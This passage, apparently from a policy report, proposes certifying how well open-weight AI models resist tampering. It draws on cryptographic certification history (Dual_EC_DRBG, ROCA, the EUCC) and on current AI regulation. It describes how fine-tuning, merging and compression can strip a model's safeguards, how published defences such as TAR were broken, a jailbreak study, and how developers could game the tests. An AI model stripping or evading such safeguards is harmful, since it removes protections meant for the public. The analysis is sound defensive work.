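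The NSA had supplied P and Q without showing how it had chosen them. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly demonstrated the problem, though they couldn't tell whether anybody knew d. NIST kept the generator in the standard for years afterwards. Programmers could generate their own points, but according to the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, a product had to use the published points to get a FIPS 140 certificate.

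In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents that described NSA efforts to influence encryption standards, and NIST advised people to stop using the generator. Nobody has published d, so the back door remains a strong suspicion.

### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked an outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how the agency makes cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, among them the cryptographer Ron Rivest and Edward Felten, whose team had attacked the SDMI watermarks. According to the committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the experts found several procedural weaknesses behind the generator's inclusion. NIST had included it despite known concerns about its security, according to the agency's own summary. NIST hadn't formally investigated the matter,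 but the committee believed the agency had reconstructed events in good faith, as far as the records and time allowed.

The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also called for better records, more involvement of outside cryptographers and open competitions where appropriate. A 2002 law directs NIST to consult other agencies, so it couldn't just stop consulting the NSA. The committee therefore told NIST to request changes wherever this requirement limited its independence.

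NIST had dropped the generator from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014, before the committee reported. In its reply, NIST (2015) promised to disclose all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also put another $6 million into cryptographic work, began to revise its agreement with the NSA and announced an appeals process. An appeal could challenge whether NIST had followed its procedures, but not the content of a standard. NIST finalised its new rules in March 2016, according to its project page.

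Disclosing the NSA's comments is an improvement. But Shumow and Ferguson's warning was public from 2007, and the generator still stayed in the standard. An open process also needs a rule requiring someone to answer serious criticism.

### CAESAR's rules

Bernstein announced CAESAR in early 2013, before the leaks, but he already regarded the NSA as an attacker. His committee could use only published analyses, so designers who disagreed with one had to respond promptly and in public. Anyone who privately lobbied a committee member could expect to be disqualified. Each submission had to discuss how someone might hide a weakness in the cipher and include a fixed statement that the designers had not done so.

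A dishonest designer can sign such a statement, as Bernstein concedes. The required explanation is more useful, because if a designer can't justify a number, others can see that the explanation is missing. Under CAESAR's rules, whoever submitted Dual_EC_DRBG would have had to explain where P and Q came from.

These rules couldn't keep everyone with a stake in the outcome away from the decision, because there are too few experts. Three of the six winning ciphers had a designer on the committee. A ban on private lobbying achieves little if designers can speak to the committee as members, so a competition also needs rules on when members must stay out of a discussion.

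In a useful version of the hidden-weakness statement for tamper resistance, designers would explain how their safeguard could look stronger than it is. TAR's designers would then have had to consider whether their method removed knowledge or only made fine-tuning unstable at first.

### Who tests open-weight models today

Developers are in the best position to test a model before release, but few report testing whether their models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The survey also covered image and video models that people commonly use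 to make deepfakes, and none of their developers reported such tests.

The survey recorded how much developers wrote, not how good their work was, and some may have run tests they didn't report. Thinking Machines has since published its fine-tuning study of Inkling, so OpenAI is no longer the only exception.

OpenAI designed and ran the study that it used to decide whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. It concluded that even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss was less capable in biology and cybersecurity than o3, one of its closed models, and didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do. The company also asked Daniel Kaufman and outside experts from METR, which evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft and unpublished details of the training data, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted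 on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

The review was serious and led to new tests, but OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided which advice to follow. Still, a developer's own tests can produce unwelcome results. Casper and colleagues note that the same study found that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

Government institutes could provide more independence, but their published tests of released models have mostly covered risks other than tampering. In September 2025, CAISI reported that when its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers had DeepSeek's weights, but this test used only prompts and did not modify the weights. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary, Howard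 Lutnick, presented the report as evidence that American AI dominates. The measurements may well be right, but a Chinese developer could still reasonably ask for a different evaluator.

Britain's AISI has worked more directly on tampering. Some of its researchers co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, which gave encouraging results for data filtering, and the institute later publicised evidence that filtering can be undone with few resources. Its willingness to report evidence against a method its own staff helped develop is a good sign, but the institute shouldn't be the only judge of that method.

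Most of the evidence against published defences comes from researchers who work for neither a developer nor a certification body, such as the academics who re-examined TAR and RepNoise. They usually start testing a defence after it is published, and they choose targets that interest them. Their careers benefit from breaking defences, so their results need checking as much as the designers' do.

### Open samples

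An independent evaluator also needs enough access to do the work. Smartcard laboratories get more than the card that customers receive. Vendors can supply "open samples", on which testers may load their own software and bypass some of the recommended protections. They can also supply cards whose secret keys the testers already know, which lets testers quickly see whether a measurement reveals anything about the key, then try the same method on a normal card. This access partly makes up for the laboratory having only a few months to find an attack, when a criminal may have years.

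Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the whole product, so its evaluators might seem to need nothing else. But the file alone doesn't show how much difference the safeguard makes, or why an attack failed. The nearest equivalents to open samples are:

- the same model without the safeguard
- for a model with several safeguards, versions with only one of them
- the code and data that the developer used to build the safeguard
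- records of the attacks that the developer tried, including those that failed

Comparisons with an unprotected model have already been useful. *Deep Ignorance* released filtered and unfiltered versions of its model, and Rosati and colleagues needed both to re-examine filtering. If a model has dangerous capabilities, the unprotected version is the most dangerous one, so evaluators would have to work on secure machines and before the release.

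Evaluators also need legal permission. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and impose terms or technical obstacles that hinder safety testing. A standard could make that promise a condition of certification.

### Four kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model, has the unprotected version and can fix problems before release | Wants to release the model and can stop testing after a reassuring result |
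| A paid laboratory | Can work to a deadline and use the same method for every model | Has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it |
| A state institute | Doesn't need the developer's money and can handle dangerous material | May favour its own country's companies or want to exploit weaknesses itself |
| The open community | Has refuted many published claims, and no single organisation controls it | Picks its own targets, usually starts after release and gains from finding failures |

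Developers should test their own models whoever certifies them, because they can repair a safeguard before anyone downloads the model. For certification, the most promising arrangement is probably for the certification body to assign a commercial laboratory and pay it from a fund that developers contribute to. This keeps the capacity of commercial laboratories and, like the experiment in Gujarat, prevents the party being evaluated from choosing its evaluator. A state institute could hold the secret test questions and repeat a random sample of the evaluations. The laboratory's name and report should be public, apart from details that would help an attacker, so that outsiders can look for what the laboratory missed and claim a bounty.

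Developers could object that a laboratory they can't choose has little reason to be quick or competent. The Orange Book shows that delay is a real problem, since a two-year evaluation would outlast most models. The certification body could set a fixed deadline and let a developer reject one assigned laboratory, provided the developer publishes its reasons.

Small developers have a stronger objection. At $200 an hour, 2,000 hours of attacks cost $400,000, more than four times the $87,500 of computing needed to pretrain a 7-billion-weight model at the prices assumed earlier. If every developer had to pay the full price, universities and small companies would stay out of the scheme. Contributions to the fund should therefore depend on the developer's size, and the amount of testing should depend on how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.

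## Maintaining and withdrawing a certificate

A certificate describes one version of a product on one date. The vendor may later change the product, and attackers get better even if it doesn't. *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents*, from the smartcard industry's trade body Eurosmart, gives the example of a passport that is valid for ten years. If the chip's software is certified a year before the first passport is issued, and factories then use it for three years, the last passports expire 14 years after the evaluation. Under the European rules of the time, the certificate showed only that the software had been secure when it was evaluated.

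### Keeping a certificate up to date

Under the EUCC, which is set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. The vendor must sell exactly the product that the laboratory evaluated. The vendor must also stop advertising the product as certified as soon as the certificate expires or the certification body suspends or withdraws it.

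A vendor that learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse it. If attackers could exploit the flaw, the vendor reports it to the certification body, which informs the national authority. The certification body can suspend the certificate while the vendor works on a remedy. If it does, the vendor must tell its customers, and ENISA publishes the suspension.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified what happens when the product or the threats to it change:

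| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| The vendor makes a minor change, which doesn't weaken the assurance | The certification body adds a maintenance report and the certificate stands |
| The vendor makes a major change, such as fixing an exploitable vulnerability | A laboratory evaluates the product again |
| The product is the same but attacks have improved | A laboratory reassesses it, and the certification body confirms, renews, narrows or withdraws the certificate |

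Treating a security fix as a major change is prudent because a hasty fix can introduce new flaws. But customers may then have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version with no certificate. The EUCC reduces this problem by letting vendors have their patching process assessed in advance.

### A standard with an end date

A whole standard can also expire. FIPS 140-3 took effect in 2019 as the successor to FIPS 140-2, the 2001 version of the US standard for cryptographic modules. From April 2022, NIST accepted FIPS 140-2 reports only if they left a certificate's end date unchanged. It set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems. After that date, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates go on NIST's Historical List.

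Historical modules keep running, but NIST tells federal agencies not to include them in new purchases, according to Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. Allison works for a company that sells Linux support, so he has a reason to stress the consequences, but this one affects any vendor with government customers.

A fixed end date retires sound modules along with weak ones, and it does nothing about a module that somebody breaks three years before that date. But nobody has to prove a particular product insecure, and vendors can plan for the date. Old editions of a test battery for AI models could expire the same way, perhaps a year after each new edition appears. The seven years that NIST allowed would be far too long for models.

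### Flaws that appear after certification

Janovsky and colleagues found little connection between a product's assurance level and its number of known vulnerabilities. They also found that, leaving out smartcards, 59% of those vulnerabilities became public after certification. In 40% of cases, the product's certificate was still valid at the time. The other 41% were already public on the day of certification, but the certified version may include a patch that the public documents don't mention.

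They also read 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to make sure it stayed off. Several updates declared the flaws outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons only in a confidential report. Such a claim can be correct, as NIST's reply about the encrypted USB drives probably was, but customers cannot check it.

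Customers often can't find out why a certificate ended. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, and only two of those products had a known vulnerability. The public record doesn't show whether the certification bodies withdrew these certificates or intended them to be short-lived. The researchers recommend publishing a reason each time.

### ROCA

In 2017 a flaw in certified Infineon chips tested these arrangements. The chips generated weak keys for RSA, an encryption and signature method. An RSA private key consists of two prime numbers, p and q, and the public key contains their product, N. The method is secure only if nobody can work out p and q from N, which is infeasible when the primes are large and random.

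Finding random primes is slow on a smartcard, because the chip has to pick a number, test it and start again if it isn't prime. Infineon's software library considered only numbers of a special form, probably to save time:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the first 39 or more primes and is fixed for each range of key sizes. "Mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a differ from key to key. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62. The chip therefore chose among 2^99 possible primes instead of about 2^256.

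Even 2^99 is too many to try one by one. But the mathematician Don Coppersmith had shown that anyone who knows about half the bits of one prime can calculate the rest. An attacker who correctly guesses the value of *a* knows the remainder of p after division by M, which is more information than Coppersmith's method needs. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues replaced M with a smaller number that divides it, which left far fewer values to guess and just enough information for the method.

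The paper's title gave the flaw its name, ROCA. Most of the team worked at CRoCS, a research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. According to the centre's page *ROCA* (2017), breaking a 1,024-bit key cost $40 to $80, and breaking a 2,048-bit key, the most common length, cost $20,000 to $40,000. The attacker needed only the public key and could tell within microseconds whether it came from a faulty chip. SecurityWeek soon reported that researchers had made the attack faster.

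The team found the flaw without seeing Infineon's code, by generating many keys on smartcards and noticing odd statistical patterns in the primes. The chips were certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL5+, and the flaw dated from 2012 or earlier. Nemec and colleagues report that card developers received the library only as compiled code, even for certification. A laboratory could still have generated thousands of keys and looked for patterns, as the researchers did, but either none tried or none recognised the patterns.

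### How Estonia found out

The researchers told Infineon on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. Estonia was among the countries with the most at stake, because people there used their identity cards to log in to thousands of services, sign contracts and vote.

On 20 June, Austria sent EU governments a notice about the flaw. It named two card products, neither of them Estonia's, and the company that had assembled them. It mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library but did not name Infineon. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) draws on interviews with 41 experts who dealt with the crisis. They recalled the notice as too general to be useful, and said that Infineon's representative in Estonia had denied in June that the Austrian problem concerned Estonia's chips. A representative of Gemalto, which made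 Estonia's cards, claimed to have warned the authorities on 15 June. ERR News' *Ratas* reports that the prime minister said this was untrue.

Estonia got a clear warning only on 30 August, from the researchers through personal contacts, two months before they were going to publish the full attack. The interviewees said the official channels from vendors and other governments had both failed, partly because they were designed for attacks that had already happened.

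Officials decided to replace the keys gradually from November. In October they still saw no reason to suspend the cards, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. But in early November they blocked the digital functions of 760,000 cards, which remained valid as ordinary identity documents (SC Magazine). Breaking every key would have cost about $15 billion, at $20,000 each, so large-scale fraud was unlikely. But a criminal might well have paid $20,000 to impersonate one rich or powerful person.

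Cardholders could install new keys at a police office or at home with a card reader. The new keys used elliptic curves, a different kind of cryptography that the chips already supported. CRoCS had found no problem with these keys, although Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures later turned out to contain the EUCLEAK flaw. *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the Estonian bank LHV, warned that the state would cancel any old keys still in use in April 2018.

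The interviewees knew of no card that anyone had broken. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) credits the remote updates and the ability to suspend keys, whereas other countries had to revoke theirs. It adds that the damage would have been much worse without the spare cryptography on the chips.

Certification did little to help in the emergency. Officials ruled out a completely new login method partly because European certification would have taken too long. One interviewee was surprised that no other country asked who had tested the update that Estonia installed instead.

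### One certified part in many products

Estonia missed the warning mainly because the fault was in a part that many products shared. Card makers buy a certified chip with a certified library, add their own software, and get another certificate for the whole, which is known in Common Criteria as a composite product. A flaw in the library can undermine every certificate that relies on it, but the certificate holders may not know which library their products use.

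Janovsky and colleagues tested whether someone with only the Austrian notice could have found the Estonian card. They started from the two products named in the notice and followed certificate references to two Infineon chips. More than 100 other certificates referred to those chips, but the Estonian card's did not, because the card used a different chip with the same library. An expert would have had to realise that the library was the common part, then search for every chip that contained that version of it. After ROCA became public, the researchers' software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

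A composite product can also be insecure when the part inside it works exactly as certified. The Athena IDProtect smartcard used a certified library from Atmel with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. Atmel stated in its security target that the fast functions had no protection against an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption. The card probably used the fast functions, and in 2019 researchers showed that its signatures leaked the private key.

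EUCC certification reports now have to list the evaluated components with their version numbers. A model's certificate needs a similar list that names the base model, the method and version of each safeguard, and any filter the developer applied to the training data. If somebody breaks an unlearning method, the certification body can then find every certified model that relies on it.

### Descendants of a model

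Open-weight models have longer and less orderly supply chains than smartcards. Casper and colleagues describe many stages of modification and redistribution, often in different countries, which make it hard to determine who is responsible for harm. Three kinds of modification are especially common:

- Fine-tuning adapts the model to a task such as answering medical questions. Even harmless training data can weaken the safeguards.
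- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. If only one of the models has a safeguard, the average may dilute it.
- Compression stores each weight less precisely. With 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4 and fits on an ordinary laptop. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and only a test can show whether the safeguard survives.

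Someone who publishes a modified model usually keeps the original's name in the new name, so users may assume the certificate still applies. The EUCC's requirement that products be "strictly identical" is the right default. The certificate covers one file, and anyone can compare a download's fingerprint with the one on the certificate. But applied strictly, the rule would exclude the compressed copies that many people run, so the developer should submit the usual compressed versions along with the original. The EUCC already allows one certificate for a series of closely related products.

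A full evaluation of each of the other descendants, at $400,000 each, is too expensive. A cheaper check would repeat the known attacks. Five attacks at $1,626 each, as in the earlier example, would cost $8,130. Passing would show that those attacks still fail after the modification, but the modification could still have introduced a new weakness. These descendants should therefore be labeled "retested against known attacks" and not "certified".

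A weakened descendant also makes the original's certificate less valuable. Suppose removing the original's safeguards costs the certified $16,420, but somebody's medical version has lost them by accident. The certificate is still accurate for the original file, but an attacker can download the medical version for free. The public entry for a certificate should therefore also record whether an unprotected version is in circulation.

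### When a certificate should lapse

The invented security target from earlier expires after twelve months, or as soon as somebody demonstrates a successful attack within its budget of $16,420. To apply this rule, the certification body has to decide which costs count toward the budget.

Suppose a researcher spends $82,000, five times the budget, on inventing an attack, including 400 hours of work and $2,000 of computing, then publishes the code. Anyone else can now repeat the attack in a day for $1,626, a tenth of the budget. The certificate should lapse, because buyers care about what an attack costs now. Most published attacks with working code will end a certificate, whatever they cost to invent. The exceptions are attacks that need a great deal of computing, skilled work or rare data each time they are run.

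Those expensive attacks can end a certificate gradually, as falling costs use up its security margin. If the cost of the cheapest known attack halves every T months, the certificate lapses after

T × log₂(margin) months

Nobody has measured T for attacks on models, so the table tries three values.

| Margin at certification | Cost halves every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
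| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 32 | 60 months | 30 months | 15 months |

If attack costs halve every six months, a one-year certificate needs a fourfold margin, so the cheapest known attack must cost at least $65,680 on the day of certification. A five-year certificate, which the EUCC allows, would need a 32-fold margin even if costs halved only once a year.

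An attack can become cheaper without any new idea, for example when a better AI agent takes over most of the skilled work. Cheaper chips matter much less, because computing is less than 3% of the $16,420 budget. Evaluators should therefore recalculate the cost of known attacks whenever much better agents appear.

The decline may also happen all at once, which no formula predicts. A certificate for TAR's original claim would have lasted about four months, until outsiders broke the defence.

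A claimed attack may not work, so the certification body should first suspend the certificate and have a second team try to repeat the attack within, say, 30 days. Attacks that researchers report privately should count too, or a developer could keep its certificate by hiding them. If the attack works, the certification body can issue a new certificate with a lower grade. The certificate's public entry should give the date of the change, the reason for it and the cost of the attack.

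### What withdrawal can still do

Estonia could make 760,000 cards useless to a thief overnight because a stolen digital identity only works if a bank or government office accepts it. Withdrawing a language model's certificate doesn't stop an attacker from using the model, because it runs on the attacker's own computer, which never has to check whether the certificate is valid. The developer can publish a repaired version, but attackers will keep the old one. If a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b lost its certificate after four months, people would already have downloaded it about 12 million times.

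Withdrawal can still affect organisations that consider certificates. Websites that distribute the model can remove it or add a warning, which would at least make it harder to find. Cloud companies can stop offering it, and government agencies can leave it out of new contracts, as they do with cryptographic modules on the Historical List. A determined attacker could still get a copy elsewhere.

The largest benefit is probably for future models. A developer who planned to rely on the same safeguard for a more capable model learns in time that it doesn't work. The certification body can also reassess other models that use the safeguard.

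A developer can't take back a released model, so it is best to discover a broken safeguard before release. The developer could first publish the safeguard on a weaker, harmless model, invite attacks for six months and release the dangerous model only if the safeguard survives. TAR would have failed this test, but a design like SIKE, which lasted more than a decade before researchers broke it, would have passed. A developer who waits therefore still needs a wide safety margin.

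## Deciding what regulators should require

Developers don't need a certificate unless a law, a contract or an important customer demands one. Governments gave the older security standards most of their force by refusing to buy uncertified products. For AI, lawmakers in the EU and California have begun to write safety duties directly into law. Only one of the main texts so far mentions fine-tuning attacks on safeguards, and signing it is voluntary.

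### How the older standards gained force

The US government requires its own agencies to follow FIPS 140 but has never required this of industry in general. A 2002 law removed the agencies' power to waive the standard, and NIST treats data that an agency encrypts with an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Many contractors who handle sensitive government data must also use validated modules.

A similar rule may explain the timing of the Windows 2000 certificate. From July 2002, American agencies could buy commercial security products for national security systems only if they had been evaluated under an approved scheme. Microsoft announced its certificate that October.

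About 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, so that vendors don't need a separate evaluation for each country. They used to accept grades up to EAL4, but a 2014 revision limited what they must accept to grades up to EAL2 and certificates based on a profile that governments and vendors from several countries wrote together. European countries recognised higher grades among themselves, but only in fields such as smartcards, where their laboratories had agreed on methods.

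These limits probably reflect what governments are willing to take on trust. The deeper an evaluation goes, the more its result depends on the laboratory. Tampering tests would have the same problem. Governments could plausibly accept one another's results from a fixed set of tests, but an American agency is unlikely to take a Chinese laboratory's word that it attacked a Chinese model for 2,000 hours and failed, or vice versa.

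The EUCC is voluntary unless another EU or national law makes it compulsory. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds an incentive to get certified. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a high-risk AI system with an EU cybersecurity certificate is legally presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

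### Side effects

Critics of compulsory certification complain most about cost and delay. A $300,000 evaluation would take 15% of the revenue from a product that earns $2 million a year, but only 0.03% from one that earns $1 billion, so large vendors have an advantage. In 2024 NIST began issuing interim FIPS certificates because vendors were waiting more than a year for a review. A wait that long is awkward for makers of encryption hardware, but it would leave AI developers, who replace their models every few months, with certificates only for outdated models.

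Certification can also discourage repairs. In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL learned that Dual_EC_DRBG, the generator with the suspected back door, didn't work at all in their validated module, even though the module had passed its tests. The fix was trivial, but changing a validated module was slow and expensive, so they left the bug in place and began removing the generator. This did no harm because apparently nobody had been using the generator, but vendors have the same reason to delay repairs that matter.

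Defenders reply that the testing catches mistakes. NIST reported in the early 2000s that about half of the first 164 modules had security flaws, which the vendors corrected during testing. NIST argued that without the programme, an agency would have had only an even chance of buying cryptography that worked correctly. NIST was praising its own programme, and attackers couldn't necessarily have exploited all of those flaws, but a test that about half the modules initially failed is still clearly useful.

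In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office reported that evaluations under the American Common Criteria scheme had exposed flaws and led some vendors to improve their development, but that the scheme included no way to measure its effectiveness. A regulator who makes tampering tests compulsory should collect evidence of whether they work from the start, for example by recording how many safeguards developers repair because of a test.

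### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models many of them run on. The robustness rules in *Article 15* (Future of Life Institute) apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They take effect in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The EU set these later dates in a package of amendments, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

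Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, poisoned components that a developer builds into a model, and inputs that cause mistakes, but it doesn't mention changes to a model's weights after release. The article is also meant to protect a system's operator from outsiders, whereas someone who tampers with an open-weight model is the operator.

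Different duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That much computing costs about $21 million at the prices assumed earlier, roughly 240 times the cost of training the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier examples. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers of such models have had to evaluate them with standardised protocols, run adversarial tests and provide "adequate" cybersecurity since August 2025. The European Commission's *Recital 114* allows the testing to be internal or external. Nolte and colleagues point out that the robustness requirement for high-risk systems has no equivalent for these models.

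An annex on technical documentation, which Springlex reproduces, does mention fine-tuning, but as one of the adaptations that a provider has to describe, not as an attack that the provider has to test.

The person who strips a model's safeguards will rarely have any of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the threshold, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about 17,000 times the computing budget in the invented security target. DEKRA, a certification company, also says that narrow fine-tuning generally doesn't create provider duties. But the legal scholar Philipp Hacker has called the legal effects of modifying these models highly uncertain.

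### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the one text that names fine-tuning attacks. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. The Commission's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

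Signatories to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model, so a company that publishes weights has to plan for people who retrain them. Signatories also have to test whether their safeguards hold under such attacks, and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

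AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits the Code with turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. However, the chapter specifies no budget, success threshold or named test for tampering. Each developer decides what "sufficiently robust" means and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

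The drafters were far more specific about theft. Developers have to protect unreleased weights against outside criminals. The chapter defines these attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That is a proper threat model, but the duty ends when the developer publishes the weights. A revised Code could similarly define the skills, time and budget of an attacker who fine-tunes a model.

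The chapter is stronger on outside evaluators. They must be financially independent of the developer, and developers must normally give them free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms would give a tampering team much of what a smartcard laboratory gets.

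But a developer can skip the outside evaluation before release if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. The chapter also describes 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. For a team of three, that is about 480 hours of work, less than a quarter of the 2,000 hours in the earlier example. Developers need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

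### European standards that are still drafts

The Act leaves technical details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard. If the Commission approves the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

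Progress has been slow. Luxembourg's official summary, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), in July listed a standard on quality management as finished and those on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as drafts. Judging by their titles, none of the major drafts it listed was specifically about general-purpose models.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is scheduled for publication in January 2027. It has sections on adversarial testing, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria, all of which a tampering standard would need. But it applies to high-risk systems, and its scope repeats Article 15's list of attacks. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This option is sensible while the field is immature, but it gives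 developers an easy way to avoid a difficult test.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip its final vote if national members approve it at the earlier consultation stage. The committee then deals with comments in the next version, so a standard could take effect with a weakness that reviewers had already reported. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. That complaint deserves attention because vendors in effect wrote the lock standard that didn't cover bumping.

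### California, Washington and Manchester

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models who earn more than $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

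SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The developer must also report incidents in which unauthorised access to weights, or modification of them, causes death or injury. Both provisions fit an intruder in a data centre better than someone who fine-tunes a model whose weights the developer has released. The law does not require a tampering test. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation, wrote an example framework that draws on SB 53 and the EU's Code, in which outside assessment "may inform decisions" about release.

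A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned in July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell whether government testers fine-tune the models they receive.

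Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its topics include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Negotiators could add tampering tests under independent checks.

| Text | Status | Treatment of changed weights |
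|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 | Poisoned components, but not changes after release |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks, with no budget or threshold |
| European cybersecurity standard | Draft | Scope matches Article 15 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Unauthorised modification, mainly of unreleased weights |
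| US access framework | Voluntary on paper | Unknown, because the details are secret |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Not among the announced topics |

### Four rules a regulator could write

A regulator could require developers to disclose their tamper-resistance tests, run a particular test, obtain an independent evaluation or reach a set level of resistance.

| Rule | What must exist first | What it would catch | How a developer could game it |
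|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the tests run | A standard form and a penalty for false statements | Developers who test nothing, and vague claims | Report weak attacks or flattering averages |
| Run a named test | A maintained battery with secret questions | Safeguards that fail against known attacks | Tune the safeguard to the battery |
| Obtain an independent evaluation | Enough qualified evaluators, secure access and a neutral way to assign and pay them | Weaknesses that only an adaptive attack exposes, and misreported results | Choose a lenient evaluator, or restrict its time and scope |
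| Meet a set level | All of the above, an agreed scale and at least one safeguard that reaches the level | Models whose safeguards are too cheap to remove | Exclude the easiest attacks from the claim |

Disclosure is the cheapest of the four options. It would pressure the many developers who publish no tampering results, because they would have to admit that they had run no tests. Developers should have to report the cheapest attack that succeeded and its total cost, including failed runs. If they only had to report "tests performed", they could list many weak ones.

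EU regulators already have some legal basis for requiring a named test, since Article 55 calls for standardised protocols. The test's price would depend heavily on the size of the model. TamperBench uses 360 runs per model. If each run cost $26, as in the earlier example of a 300-million-token attack on a model with 7 billion weights, the full test would cost $9,360. For a model a hundred times larger, it would cost $936,000. The regulator might let developers of very large models use fewer runs, but the search for settings that break the safeguard would then be less thorough.

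Independent evaluation is limited mainly by the number of skilled people. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. If each released four models a year and every evaluation took 2,000 hours, the work would occupy 20 to 60 people full time and cost $8 million to $24 million a year at $200 an hour. That seems affordable for the companies. But the drafters warned that hundreds of models may pass the computing threshold within a few years. A regulator would then have to reserve full evaluations for the most dangerous ones.

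Requiring a set level of tamper resistance is the only one of these rules that would itself stop a release. Suppose a regulator requires grade 5 on the cost scale proposed earlier, meaning that removing the safeguards must cost at least $100,000. No published test shows that any current safeguard reaches that level, so the rule would effectively ban open weights for every model it covered.

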